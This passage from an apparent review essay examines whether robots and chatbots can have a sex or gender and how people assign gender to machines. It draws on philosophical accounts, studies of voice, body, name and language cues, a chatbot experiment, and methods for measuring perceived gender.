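Even if biological classification is itself social, as a defender of robot sex could argue, sex and gender would still be two classifications. Ásta, whom Sparrow and colleagues also cite, treats sex as a legal status. On that view, a robot has at most a gender unless a government registers it as male or female. Accepting trans people's genders does not commit anyone to the social account of sex. In *Reconceptualizing Gender from the Stream of Life*, Sandis and Moyal-Sharrock (2024) argue that people can fully support trans people without denying that biological sex is real. Someone who agrees with them can accept that trans women are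 women and still deny that a robot has a sex.

It is also doubtful that people treat robots as they treat men and women. Søraa points out that people give female names to boats and robot vacuum cleaners, but a name and a pronoun don't make a boat female. Treating someone as female usually involves more, such as assuming that she may be able to become pregnant or directing her to the women's toilets. Haslanger's own definition of a woman depends on supposed signs of a female role in reproduction, and users who hear a high-pitched voice from a smart speaker don't conclude that the device could bear children. They treat the machine as female in only some respects. That makes its perceived gender worth studying, but it doesn't show that the machine is female "in the same way" as a person.

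Observers can also disagree about a robot's gender. Søraa told kjonnsforskning.no that many people in the West gender Pepper, a humanoid robot with a high-pitched voice, as female, but that people at his university commonly call it "him". If social recognition determined sex, Pepper's sex would depend on who was observing it. Sparrow and colleagues accept a version of this, since they expect that a robot might be male in one society and female in another. They also imagine users who insist that robots have no sex or gender but talk to them and move around them as if they did. The social account needs a way to decide whether what such users say about robots or how they treat them should count as recognition.

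### Sex as self-identification

Some people hold that a person's sex depends on how that person identifies, although many researchers would call this gender identity. This view appears to rule out robots having a sex, because they have no felt sense of being male or female. Sparrow and colleagues reply that a robot could be programmed to announce its sex. Drawing on earlier work by Simone Alesich and Michael Rigby, they add that a more sophisticated machine might learn its sex from how people treated it and adjust its behaviour, which would give it something like a felt sex.

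A machine can announce a sex without identifying with it. A developer can instruct a chatbot to answer as a woman in the morning and as a man in the afternoon, and it will do both equally fluently. We give weight to what people say about themselves because we assume they have a sense of themselves to report. Sparrow and colleagues agree that if having a sex requires conscious thought or experience, a robot that isn't sentient can't have a sex. In 2023 they saw little evidence that robots would become sentient in the foreseeable future. If a machine did have such experiences, it might have a gender identity, but showing that it also had a sex would require a further argument.

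Self-identification does not explain sex well in humans and other animals either. It implies that newborn babies have no sex, and that a cow's sex is a completely different kind of thing from a person's. It also conflicts with the social recognition account, because if other people's judgements help to determine someone's sex, self-identification alone cannot determine it. So the fact that robots fail this test is only weak evidence that they cannot have a sex.

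### Three machines compared

The table applies the four accounts to a text chatbot, a humanoid robot with a female voice but no sexed anatomy, and a robot with genitals. It assumes that none of the three is sentient.

| Machine | Reproductive biology | Body others would recognise as sexed | Social recognition | Self-identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot | No sex | No sex, because it has no body | A sex only if people treat it as male or female | No sex, whatever it writes about itself |
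| Humanoid with a female voice and no sexed anatomy | No sex | Probably no sex, unless its overall shape is enough | Female, if people treat it as female | No sex, even if it announces one |
| Robot with genitals | No sex | Male or female, according to its anatomy | Male or female, according to how people treat it | No sex, even if it announces one |

Suppose a robot has male genitals under its clothes, but a woman's voice and name. It would be male on the account based on recognisable bodies, because that account depends on how people would respond if they knew its anatomy. On the social account, it would be female for as long as people didn't know. The same conflict can arise for a human being, whose chromosomes, gonads and personal history also have to be considered.

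Machines without sexed anatomy, such as chatbots and most voice assistants, can realistically have a sex only under the social account. Most researchers would describe sex in this sense as gender. It therefore seems clearer to say that users perceive such a machine as female than to say that it is female, and this wording doesn't require settling the philosophical dispute.

### Genders specific to machines

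Søraa has proposed the term "mechanical gender" for what robots have. According to *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022), mechanical gender mirrors the physical and social aspects of human gender but remains different from them. Søraa starts from a common distinction in psychology between biological, social and psychological gender. In his view, robots can't have biological gender, but they acquire social gender from features such as shoulders and voices. He finds psychological gender the most interesting, and asks how anyone would program a robot to believe that it was a woman in her fifties.

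One of Søraa's cases is Matsukoroid, a robot copy of the Japanese comedian Matsuko, who is male and presents himself as a woman. The robot looks exactly like him and has had its own television show. Søraa wonders whether it is male, female or queer. The term "mechanical gender" is useful here because the robot copies Matsuko's presentation but not the male body that this presentation contrasts with.

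In *Mechanical Genders* (2017), Søraa also describes robots with an "anything is fine" gender, which the user decides, and many of these look like animals. He finds that robots become more gendered as they become more humanlike, and that gendering them is hard to avoid in Western languages because speakers often need a gendered pronoun. In Japanese, gender can matter less. According to Perugia and Lisy, he concludes that humanoid robots can't be "genderless", because ideas about gender affect how designers and users think about human beings in general. This is plausible as a prediction about users, but it doesn't show that every user will assign a gender to every humanoid.

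Robertson compares robots with actors in Japan's Kabuki theatre, where men play women's roles, and in the all-female Takarazuka Revue, where women play men. These actors use hair, clothes, voice and gesture to present a gender, and robot designers use the same means. Robertson calls these markers "cultural genitals", a phrase from the sociological work of Suzanne Kessler and Wendy McKenna, because people in daily life judge one another's gender by them rather than by actual genitals. In a 2008 play, two Wakamaru robots played a robot couple, with the male Takeo in a bow tie and the female Momoko in an apron.

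But Robertson also argues that robots differ from actors, because designers build cultural genitals into a robot from the outset to suit its intended job. This makes a robot's gender "comparable to human biological sex" in that it is fixed at first. The comparison applies only to timing, since this supposedly fixed gender can be easy to change. Hiroshi Ishiguro's laboratory built a female android, Geminoid-F, and was training it as an intake nurse when members of the public asked why the laboratory used only female robots for nursing. Its makers changed its hair and clothes, lowered its voice, and presented it as a man called Kurokawa. Robertson describes the robot as "cross-dressed". Unlike a Kabuki actor playing a woman, whose male body differs from the role, Geminoid-F differed from Kurokawa only in its earlier hair, clothes and voice.

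In *Gendered Robots*, Alesich and Rigby (2017) agree with Søraa that robots have no "organic" gender or sexuality. They say that people assign gender to a robot through its form, its role or both, or assign none. They criticise designers for overlooking how loosely gender is connected to human bodies. They suggest that people may begin to ask why human gender should be fixed if a change of wig and clothing can turn a female robot into a male one. They also expect gendered robots to strengthen existing stereotypes. Both effects are possible, but the ease of changing a robot is weak evidence about people, whose bodies, histories and wishes aren't replaced by a change of appearance.

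### Why an unmarked machine may still have a gender

Alesich and Rigby report that people in robotics usually recognise three options for a robot, male, female and genderless, and assume that machines are genderless. Sparrow and colleagues warn against assuming that a robot will have no gender if its designer leaves out long hair, a beard and a gendered name. Feminist critics have long argued that people treat the male body as the normal one and notice the female body as a departure from it. On many toilet doors a figure in a skirt means "women" and a plain figure means "men", but at a pedestrian crossing the same plain figure means "people". Users may likewise think of a plain robot as male even if nobody has marked it as male.

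Perugia and Lisy explain how this can happen by separating gender encoding, in which designers add gender cues, from gender decoding, in which users assign a gender. Even if designers add no cues, users seem to assign a gender spontaneously. They have done so even with the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner. The parents who made picture-book animals masculine did something similar.

People don't always see an unmarked robot as male, though. Mitsubishi originally presented Wakamaru as male, with a body based partly on samurai armour and a name taken from a famous samurai's childhood. By 2010 its website described the robot as "neither set to male nor female", and Robertson noticed that an English page had the name "Wakamaru" in a different typeface where "he" or "his" would have been. Yet almost all of her students in Michigan see a female robot when she shows them a picture, because its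 body looks to them like a petticoat. The robot's shape still suggested a gender after the company changed the pronouns.

A machine can also have no gender in anyone's eyes. Sparrow and colleagues give forklifts and autonomous quadcopters as possible examples. This seems harder to achieve with a humanoid. Alesich and Rigby describe the Telenoid, a Japanese humanoid that its developers designed without a gender. Journalists called it creepy, and researchers later wrote a science-fiction back-story that made it male, which had some effect on how much people liked it. The Telenoid looks not quite human in other ways too, so its lack of gender may not have been what disturbed people.

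People don't usually say what they take for granted, so if someone never mentions a robot's gender, it is hard to tell what they assume about it. They may have assumed that the robot is male, or they may not think of it in terms of gender at all. The difference might show only when the robot first speaks in a woman's voice. A person who had assumed it was male would probably be surprised, while a person who had made no assumption would just learn what it sounds like.

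## Which cues lead people to assign a gender to a machine

People who call a machine "he" or "she" are usually responding to features they associate with men or women, such as a deep voice, long hair, a name or a job. Researchers call these gender cues. Some copy human bodies, while others come from dress, language or social roles.

### From the designer to the user

Suppose a designer gives a hotel's reception robot a high voice, the name Mary and a scarf. Perugia and Lisy would call this encoding a gender. A guest who hears the voice and calls the robot "she" has decoded a gender. The designer could have avoided encoding by choosing a robot with few human features, or minimized it by leaving off the name and the scarf, but had no such control over what the guest decoded.

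Users may also decode a different gender from the one the designer encoded. Perugia and Lisy describe an experiment with a robot that had a dampened female voice, in which 73 per cent of participants put the robot in the wrong gender category and 70 per cent gave it a man's name. Users also decoded a gender in the Roomba, although its designers had not encoded one.

Perugia and Lisy reviewed 35 papers. In each, researchers gave the same humanoid robot at least two genders. They encoded gender through the robot's voice in 28 studies, its name in 16 and its face in six. They used clothes and colour in three studies each, and hairstyle and body shape in two each.

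In 19 of the 28 studies that changed the voice, the researchers also changed something else, usually the name. If participants hear a deep voice from a robot called John and rate it as male, the researchers can't tell which cue led to the rating. Grassini and Guidi (2026) point out that social robots always present several cues at once, whereas earlier research has generally examined cues in isolation. Changing the name and the voice to suggest the same gender doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't show what people do when the two disagree.

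### Voice and body shape

The pitch of a voice depends mainly on its fundamental frequency, the number of times per second the vocal cords open and close. Two papers in the review cite work by Clifford Nass and Scott Brave, who reported that people perceive a voice at about 110 hertz (cycles per second) as male and one at about 210 hertz, nearly an octave higher, as female. These are typical values with no sharp boundary between them. Men's and women's voices overlap in pitch, and listeners also respond to intonation and to the resonance of the throat and mouth.

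In people, voice pitch depends partly on sex, because testosterone changes the vocal cords. A smart speaker's software can produce a pitch of 110 hertz as easily as 210. A designer who chooses one of these pitches to make the device seem like a man or a woman is using a bodily marker of sex to convey a social gender.

Most of the researchers in the review didn't explain their choice of voice. They typically used the default male and female voices in commercial speech software, so the software company had chosen many of the cues that made a voice sound male or female.

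Designers can likewise copy the shape of a human body. Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse (2019), in *The (fe)male robot*, noted that researchers had neglected body shape as a gender cue, and tested it by changing the shoulder width and waist-to-hip ratio of a robot's torso. The ratio is waist size divided by hip size, so a lower ratio means a narrower waist relative to the hips.

Perugia and Lisy report that the drawing meant to look male had a waist-to-hip ratio of 0.9 and full-width shoulders, while the one meant to look female had a ratio of 0.5 and shoulders 80 per cent as wide. Participants had no voice, name or clothing to go on, so shape alone was enough for them to see the genders the researchers intended.

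The drawings don't show which of the two proportions mattered more, because the researchers changed both together. The female drawing was also exaggerated, since few women have waists close to half the size of their hips, and a subtler difference might have had a weaker effect. In people, these proportions depend on bone, muscle and fat, which sex hormones influence, whereas a robot's designers can choose them for style as long as the parts fit inside.

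### Faces, clothes and names

Robot faces combine bodily markers with signs of grooming. The default female faces for two robots, Furhat and Socibot, have thinner eyebrows, rosier cheeks and redder lips than the male ones. In one study, researchers gave a robot pink lips to make it female and grey lips to make it male. Thin eyebrows and red lips come more from plucking and lipstick than from anatomy, so these faces copy gender expression at least as much as sex.

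Encoding gender in a face can be as simple as moving a slider in FaceGen, the program one team used to make male and female faces for the Furhat robot. Perugia and Lisy thought the female face also had whiter skin in the published pictures, so people who reacted differently to the two faces may have been responding to more than gender.

Clothes and colours signal gender only by custom. One team put a blue bow tie with white dots on the male version of a robot and a pink ribbon on the female version. Another used a man's hat for the male version and pink earmuffs for the female version. Researchers also chose pairs of names, such as John and Joan or Nero and Nera. One team called the robot Taylor in both conditions and changed only the pronoun, the smallest gender cue in the review.

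Names seem to matter outside the laboratory too. In *Alexa, Google, Siri*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues collected 39,123 English-language reviews and forum posts about three voice assistants in March 2021 and used software to identify which pronouns referred to the assistants. In reviews on Google's app store, 76.5 per cent of the pronouns for Amazon's Alexa were "she" or "her". On a Reddit forum about Apple's Siri, the figure was 81.2 per cent, even though Siri also had male voices. For Google Assistant, the figures were only 36.8 per cent on the app store and 11.2 per cent on Reddit, and most people wrote "it".

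Google Assistant and Alexa both had female voices by default, but only Alexa had a person's name. The name is therefore a likely reason for the difference, though the products also differed in other ways. The percentages leave out anyone who wrote only "Alexa" or "the device" instead of using a pronoun.

All three companies had said that their assistants had no gender. Apple programmed Siri to answer that it was genderless, "like cacti and certain species of fish". Amazon's branding guidelines denied that Alexa had a gender identity, in a passage that also called Alexa "she". A pronoun like this suggests how the writer sees the machine and also cues readers to assign it a gender.

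Abercrombie and colleagues also tested whether the assistants' answers were gendered. They asked each assistant 100 questions and measured how closely the words in its answers were associated with lists of male and female words. The answers were associated almost equally with both lists. The test was weak because few of the words in the answers could have suggested a gender. Still, the result gives no reason to think that users were responding to the wording rather than to the name and the voice.

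### What the machine does

A machine's actions can lead people to assign it a gender even when it looks gender-neutral. Askin, Saltık and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Gendered Actions with a Genderless Robot*. They first surveyed 54 people to find out which actions seemed masculine and which feminine, then asked 76 people to rate several robots and selected one that seemed neutral. They made short animations of that robot performing the actions and showed them to 102 people, who rated it as more feminine when it performed feminine actions and more masculine when it performed masculine ones.

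Each participant gave their own view of the robot and estimated how society would see it. The robot's actions affected both ratings, but they had a stronger effect on the estimates of society's view. Participants may have been less influenced by stereotypes than they thought other people were, or they may have been reluctant to admit their own stereotypes. Their answers to a questionnaire about gender norms predicted how they thought society would rate the feminine actions, but not how they rated those actions themselves.

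Jobs can have a similar effect. *Designing Robot Identity* (2024) tested voices and clothes separately, then combined them in videos of a robot working as a medical professional or a hotel receptionist. It found that the voice and the clothes could both change the robot's perceived gender, and that the task also affected it. An action or a job can suggest a gender without any marker of sex, but only because people share ideas about who normally does it.

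The setting doesn't always have this effect. Roesler, Heuring and Onnasch (2023), in *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, describe an earlier experiment with robots that had no obvious gender cues and worked in social, service or industrial settings. Most people thought of the robots in neutral or functional terms. Those who assigned a gender chose male more often than female in all three settings. A label such as "service" may not bring a gender to mind because it is much less specific than a video of a robot doing something stereotypically feminine.

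### Language and culture

Some languages make it difficult for a machine to talk about itself without a gender. In Urdu, a person who says "I will do" chooses between the masculine *karunga* and the feminine *karungi*. In *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) built a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health, which 13 young women in Lahore used for two weeks. The chatbot could write in Roman Urdu (Urdu in the Latin alphabet). The researchers hadn't told it to present itself as male or female, but it referred to itself with *karungi*. One participant hesitated to ask personal questions because she didn't know whether the chatbot was male or female, and began to ask them once she concluded that it was female.

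Shahnawaz and colleagues attribute the feminine forms to the language. Its grammar required a gendered form, but the model could have used the masculine *karunga*. The subject of menstruation, the instruction to be friendly and supportive, or the Urdu texts in the model's training data may have influenced the choice. Whatever the reason, the feminine forms were a clear gender cue that no designer had chosen. Not every user saw the chatbot as female, and some described it as a machine, a robot or AI. Three of the 13 users wrote to it only in English, where "I will do" has no gender.

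Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026) give Japanese as another example in *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender*. Japanese has several words for "I", and some sound masculine, such as *boku*, or feminine, such as *atashi*. But speakers can use a more neutral word or leave the pronoun out, so a designer can avoid marking gender in a way that the Urdu verb doesn't allow. People in different countries may also see the gender of the same body differently, as they have with the robot Pepper.

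The grammatical gender of the word "robot" might also affect how people see the machine. In German the word is masculine, *der Roboter*. Roesler and colleagues showed pictures of robots to 41 German speakers and 41 English speakers, and called each robot a "robotic system", which is neuter in German. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how male or female they found the robots.

In a second study, they showed four fairly neutral robots to 111 German speakers. A third of the participants read a grammatically feminine description ("the robotic machine"), a third a masculine one and a third a neuter one. The wording made no significant difference to the average ratings, which were 42.2, 43.7 and 43.6 respectively on a scale from 0 for male to 100 for female.

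The participants also gave the robots 444 names. Those who read the masculine wording gave 35 male names, compared with 24 after the feminine wording and 18 after the neuter. This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Those who read the feminine wording gave only four female names, fewer than either of the other groups. Roesler and colleagues conclude that masculine wording tends to strengthen a male impression, but the evidence for this is weak.

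The Urdu verb may be a stronger cue than a German noun because it normally matches the gender of the person speaking, while the gender of a German noun is often arbitrary. The German word for "spoon" is masculine and the word for "fork" is feminine, but German speakers don't infer that a spoon is male or a fork is female.

### Robots that nobody marked

For their first study, Roesler and colleagues chose 15 robots without obvious markers such as haircuts or make-up, removed the logos and coloured every robot grey and white. On the same scale, where 50 is halfway between male and female and lower scores are more male, the five least humanlike robots averaged 47.8, the middle five 44.5 and the five most humanlike 34.4. Ten of the 15 scored significantly below 50, and the other five didn't differ significantly from 50.

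People saw the least humanlike robots as close to gender-neutral, so the humanlike body seems to be responsible for much of the tendency to see robots as male. If the cause were simply an association between technology and men, those robots should have seemed clearly male too. Earlier research had linked a robot's perceived masculinity to arms and legs, and its perceived femininity to surface features such as long hair and eyelashes. People seem to see a plain humanoid body as male unless surface features suggest otherwise.

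Participants in this study saw the robot eNuvo in grey and rated it as male, while people in another team's dataset saw it in its original metallic pink and rated it as feminine. The two teams also used different rating scales, so colour may not account for all of the difference.

Masculine cues may have had little effect because people already saw the plain version as male. Two experiments in Perugia and Lisy's review support this explanation. In one, participants rated a robot without added cues as more male than the robot in the man's hat. In the other, participants rated a neutral face no differently from a male one.

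Nearly four fifths of the 444 names in the second study had no clear gender. Of these, 218 were functional, such as "helper", and 130 were nicknames that the researchers didn't count as male or female. The remaining names were male four times as often as female (77 to 19), but this doesn't mean that most people think of most robots as men. A scale that runs only from male to female can't show when people assign no gender, because it doesn't let them answer that the question doesn't apply.

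### What people infer from writing alone

A text chatbot has no body or voice, so people must judge its gender from its words and from any name, picture or job its developers give it. In an experiment that Fadaei and colleagues published in November 2026, participants had only the words. The 1,060 American adults each had five three-minute chats with one of three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5), which produced 5,264 usable conversations.

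For each chat, the researchers' software gave the model a random number from 0 to 6. The model's instructions defined 0 as very masculine language, 3 as neither masculine nor feminine, and 6 as very feminine, and required the model to match its tone, wording and style to the number. The instructions included no examples, so the model had to rely on its training. It also had to write like a real person, in messages of up to 200 characters, without emojis, a name or any statement of its gender.

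Participants knew they were chatting with an AI, and afterwards 90 per cent said their partner had seemed to be one. After each chat, they rated the partner on the same seven-point scale and explained their choice.

| Instruction to the model | Number in the prompt | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 | 2 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 | 2 |
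| Neither masculine nor feminine | 3 | 2.73 | 3 |
| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 | 3 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 | 4 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 | 5 |

The mean rating rose at every step, so the models could convey a gender in a few short messages. Given feminine instructions, the models wrote longer replies and used words such as "aww" and "sweetie". Some participants found this warm, and others found it annoying or infantilising. Given masculine instructions, the models wrote shorter, more direct replies, which participants called logical or rude. One participant compared a very masculine Mistral partner to a "gym bro". The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the results and didn't count how often each cue appeared.

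The instructions covered six points, but the mean ratings covered only two and a half. Fadaei and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the means were closer to the midpoint. Participants may have found the partners only moderately masculine or feminine, or they may have disagreed with one another. Some were reluctant to rely on stereotypes, and people also differ in what they mean by "very". The scale adds to the effect because nobody can rate a partner below 0, so any disagreement about a very masculine partner pulls the mean upwards.

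The medians suggest that these reasons didn't apply equally at both ends. When the model was meant to be very feminine, at least half of the ratings were 5 or 6, and a minority of much lower ratings brought the mean down to 4.27. When it was meant to be very masculine, at least half of the ratings were 2 or higher. The typical participant saw that partner as only slightly masculine, so the compression at that end wasn't just the result of a few people who disagreed.

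The largest step between neighbouring means was 0.79, from "neither" to "slightly feminine". The difference between "slightly masculine" and "very masculine" was only 0.51. Readers may notice a little femininity more easily than extra masculinity, which would fit the pink robot. But the models may also have changed their writing more at that step, for instance by starting to use pet names. Nobody measured the writing separately from the participants' reactions to it, so the results fit either explanation.

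The topic of conversation also affected the ratings. Each chat was about sports, relationships or commuting, or had no set topic. Under the masculine instructions, participants rated the sports chats as the most masculine and the relationship chats as the least masculine for all three models. These differences mostly shrank as the instructions became more feminine, perhaps because words like "darling" were already a strong cue.

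The topic of a chat sometimes outweighed its style. One participant rated a partner as slightly masculine, although its instruction was "very feminine", because it knew about mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother". Another took football as a masculine cue, then remembered that she was a woman and had watched a game the day before. Topics seem to influence readers of a chat much as actions influenced viewers of the robot videos.

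Under the masculine instructions, people generally rated GPT-5.5 as less masculine than the other two models. Mistral Medium 3.5 had the highest ratings at the feminine end. Women and men gave similar ratings when the instruction was very masculine or very feminine, but for instructions nearer the middle, women tended to rate the models as slightly more masculine than men did. All participants knew from the start that their task was to judge gender, so the experiment shows which gender people assign when asked, but not how often they would think about gender otherwise.

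### Whether people take chatbots to be male

When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine", the mean rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of 3. With 737 conversations, the difference from 3 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and the median rating was exactly 3.

Fadaei and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier findings. Wong and Kim reported in 2023 that people were more likely to perceive ChatGPT as male than as female, and that the abilities it displayed affected their perception. In 2025, Han and colleagues found that people saw gender-neutral chatbots as male by default, both when asked directly and in implicit measures, which infer an association without asking about it. A chatbot's occupation could weaken the effect.

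These findings are consistent with the reviews that call Alexa "she", because a default applies only where there are no stronger cues, and developers often supply them. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of the names, pictures and descriptions that developers had given to text chatbots. It found that more than 75 per cent of the gendered chatbots were presented as female. The same person might therefore call a shop's chatbot "she" because its name is Emma, and still assume that a chatbot without a name is male.

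The rating of 2.73 is weaker evidence for such a default than it may appear, because the models had been told to avoid masculine and feminine language, in a prompt that also described both extremes. A model might do this by removing the warmth and exclamations that it associates with women, and readers could take the remaining plain style as masculine. The lean would then come partly from how the model produces neutral language. It could also come from readers who assume that a chatbot is male until something suggests otherwise. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to rerun some of the chats with nothing about gender in the prompt.

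## How researchers measure a machine's perceived gender

A rating such as 2.73 depends on the question as well as the chatbot. Fadaei and colleagues gave participants one scale from masculine to feminine, so everyone had to place the chatbot somewhere on it. Other researchers have asked people to choose "male" or "female", to name the machine, or to say in their own words whether it has a gender. Perceived gender exists only in people's minds, so researchers cannot examine the machine to correct the results of a badly worded question.

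### Experiments that left the question out

In their 2026 review, Seaborn and colleagues looked for papers from 2014 to 2024 in which researchers measured how people perceived the gender of a robot, avatar, voice assistant or similar machine. They assessed 191 full papers and included 51. They excluded 54 others because the researchers had manipulated a machine's gender, for instance by giving it a male or female voice, without measuring how participants perceived it.

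Those 54 papers make up 28.3 per cent of the 191. This makes the problem look smaller than it is, because another 60 of the 191 weren't about machine gender at all. It is more informative to set the 54 papers beside the 51 that did measure perceived gender. On that comparison, slightly more than half of 105 papers left the measurement out. (Seaborn and colleagues write "one-third" in one place and "almost half" in another.)

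Perugia and Lisy found a similar gap in the 35 papers on humanoid robots they reviewed. Thirteen had no manipulation check, a test of whether participants perceived what the experimenter intended. In three more, the researchers asked participants about the robot's gender but didn't test the answers statistically. In the other 19, the researchers did both.

The robot with the dampened female voice, which 73 per cent of participants misclassified, shows why the check matters. It gave health advice on video in a 2006 experiment by Aaron Powers and Sara Kiesler. (Perugia and Lisy attach the result to an earlier paper that Powers co-wrote, but only the 2006 experiment asked participants to name the robot.)

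"Misclassified" means only that the answer differed from what the researchers intended, since nothing else about the robot made it female. But without the check, they would have reported every result for this robot as an effect of a female voice. If participants had followed its advice unusually often, the researchers might have concluded that people trust female robots on health, even though most participants thought the robot was male.

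Regrouping participants in such a study by the gender they perceived can bias the results, because researchers randomly assign the voices but not the perceptions. The minority who heard the dampened voice as female might be older, or know more women with low voices, and those differences could also affect how they responded to the advice. It is safer to find a better voice in a pilot study and run the experiment again.

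Pilots are also limited by what they leave out. In the pilot for *Designing Robot Identity*, participants heard each voice only as an audio file, without a name or a task. This isolates the voice, but it can't show how the voice will come across from a robot with a body and a job.

A study can also pass a statistical check when its robots differ little in perceived gender. Perugia and Lisy count 15 of the 19 statistical checks as fully successful, and most of the problems involved neutral robots, conflicting cues or altered voices. One of the successes was a study by Ghazali and colleagues, in which the male robot averaged 5.50 and the female robot 6.07 on a scale between masculine and feminine, probably with seven points. The difference was statistically significant, but if both averages come from the same scale, participants placed the two robots on the same side of the midpoint and saw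 them as having much the same gender.

### The instruments in use

Seaborn and colleagues report measures for 50 of their 51 papers. They left out a study in which a voice assistant described its own gender. Some papers used more than one measure, so the summary table lists 56, although they give the total as 58 in their discussion.

| What researchers recorded | Measures | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
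| The gender that participants assigned | 24 | A choice between "male", "female" and perhaps a third option |
| Gendered traits | 23 | Ratings of how masculine, feminine or warm the machine seems |
| Language about the machine | 4 | Pronouns in interviews or written answers |
| The name that participants gave it | 2 | An open question |
| An avatar's similarity to the participant | 2 | Ratings of resemblance or embodiment |
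| Implicit associations | 1 | A timed sorting task |

Forced choice is the simplest format, and the answers are easy to count. One paper in the review offered only "male" and "female". Seven added a third option, which was "unsure" in three of them and "neutral", "neither", "non-binary/3rd gender" or "genderless" in one each. A participant who ticks "unsure" is expressing uncertainty, not describing the robot as "genderless", so counting the third options together across the seven studies would combine different answers.

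An open question lets participants say that a machine has no gender, or name one that the researchers hadn't thought of. In rural India, for example, researchers asked people whether they thought a robot had a gender and, if so, what it was. But the question still brings gender to mind in people who might not have considered it, and researchers then have to sort the answers into categories.

Studies with children need simpler formats. One team used a scale from "a lot like a boy" to "a lot like a girl" and let children answer "not either". Another asked them to pick a picture of a man or a woman. A third study had participants choose among pictures of a woman, a man, a neutral human, a cyborg and a cartoon robot. Pictures are useful for people who can't read well, but the picture of a neutral human depends on how the artist thinks such a person looks.

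Researchers use trait inventories to infer a machine's perceived gender from qualities that people associate with men or women. The best known is the Bem Sex Role Inventory, whose manual dates from 1981. It has 60 items, 20 each for masculinity, femininity and androgyny, and links masculinity to agency (pursuing goals) and femininity to communality (caring about others). Three papers in the review each used a different selection of its items, so their scores are hard to compare. Seaborn and colleagues also doubt that a list this old matches current ideas about men and women.

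A more basic problem with using warmth or agency to measure perceived gender is that it can assume the stereotype an experiment is meant to test. Many experimenters want to know whether people stereotype a female robot as warm. They can't find out if they treat a high warmth score as evidence that participants saw the robot as female. They need to measure perceived gender separately and then test whether it predicts warmth.

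In two studies, researchers inferred an avatar's perceived gender from how closely participants identified with it. This works only if researchers know how participants see their own gender. One team also combined the feeling that the avatar's body was one's own with the feeling of controlling it, although people can control an avatar without feeling that they look like it. The combined scale's Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently answers to a scale's items go together, was −0.48. Useful scales normally have values well above zero, and a negative value means that answers to the items tended to move in opposite directions.

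Names and pronouns let researchers measure perceived gender without mentioning gender to participants. A participant who calls a robot "he" in a written answer has probably revealed something about how they see it. But names and pronouns need interpretation. "Sam" can be short for Samuel or Samantha, and researchers from another country may not recognise a name as a man's or a woman's. Most of the names that Roesler and colleagues collected had no clear gender, which could mean that participants saw no gender or that they just liked the name "helper". Participants may also copy a pronoun from the instructions.

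Implicit tests measure how strongly people associate a machine's gender with other concepts. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words or pictures with two keys, and they usually respond faster when they already associate the categories that share a key. Roesler and colleagues used it to look for associations between masculine or feminine robots and occupations. Because the test requires robots that participants already see as masculine or feminine, it can't show whether they would have given a plain robot a gender.

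Seaborn and colleagues also recommend using drawings. Participants might listen to a voice and sketch the robot they imagine, and researchers could count features such as long hair. Participants could leave gender out of their sketches, but researchers would still have to decide which features count as signs of gender, much as they do with names.

### Three ways to reach the middle of a scale

The midpoint of a scale from masculine to feminine is hard to interpret, even though it seems to be the natural score for a machine without a gender. The following invented example shows why. Ten people rate each of three robots, first on one scale from 1 (masculine) to 7 (feminine), and then on separate scales for masculinity and femininity, where 1 means "not at all" and 7 means "very".

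| Invented robot | What the ten people perceive | Mean on the single scale | Mean masculinity | Mean femininity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All see neither masculinity nor femininity | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | All see a good deal of both | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| C | Five see only masculinity and five see only femininity | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three robots have the same average on the single scale. Separate scales distinguish robot A, which people see as neither, from robot B, which they see as both. But the averages on those scales aren't enough to identify robot C, because ten people who each saw a moderate amount of both would produce the same averages. To recognise robot C, readers need to see how the answers were spread. On the single scale, everyone gave robots A and B a 4, while half gave robot C a 1 and half gave it a 7.

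*Exploring Human's Gender Perception and Bias toward Non-Humanoid Robots* (2023) reports a pilot at the University of Luxembourg in which 30 people rated voices for the four-legged robot Spot from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine). The neutral voice averaged 3.2, close to the midpoint of the scale, but its ratings varied more than those of the other voices. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically fall from the average, was 1.2, compared with 0.4 for the male voice and 0.3 for the female one. Many participants must have heard the neutral voice as masculine or feminine and disagreed about which.

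Researchers also label the midpoint differently, and *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) called it "ambiguous". To choose between two candidates for an ambiguous voice, the researchers had sixteen people rate them on a five-point scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine). The more feminine candidate averaged 2.65, significantly below 3, so the researchers judged the other one more ambiguous. A voice that everyone heard as neither feminine nor masculine would have passed the same test. However, the researchers also analysed the names that participants gave the voices, which provided a second source of evidence.

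Fadaei and colleagues labelled the midpoint of their scale "neither masculine nor feminine". One participant who chose it explained that "both men and women can enjoy basketball". This person meant that the chatbot's interest in basketball fitted either gender, not that the chatbot lacked masculine and feminine qualities. Someone reluctant to guess would also have had no better answer than the midpoint. The score of 2.73 for chatbots with the neutral instruction may therefore combine different judgements.

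For these reasons, separate scales for masculinity and femininity are usually the better choice. *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments* (2022) followed Bem in rating a robot's masculinity and femininity on separate seven-point scales. Survey researchers also use separate scales for people. In *Gender expression appraisals in introductory physics courses* (2026), students rated their own femininity, masculinity and androgyny on three scales, and then rated how they thought most people saw them.

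A single scale also forces any machine rated more feminine to be rated less masculine, and people don't always respond that way. Perugia and Lisy describe an experiment in which Paetzel and colleagues tested a robot whose face and voice could suggest different genders, with participants who were about 12 years old on average. The two mismatched versions, a male face with a female voice and the reverse, differed in how feminine they seemed but not in how masculine. On a single scale, this result would have looked like a modest shift from masculine to feminine.

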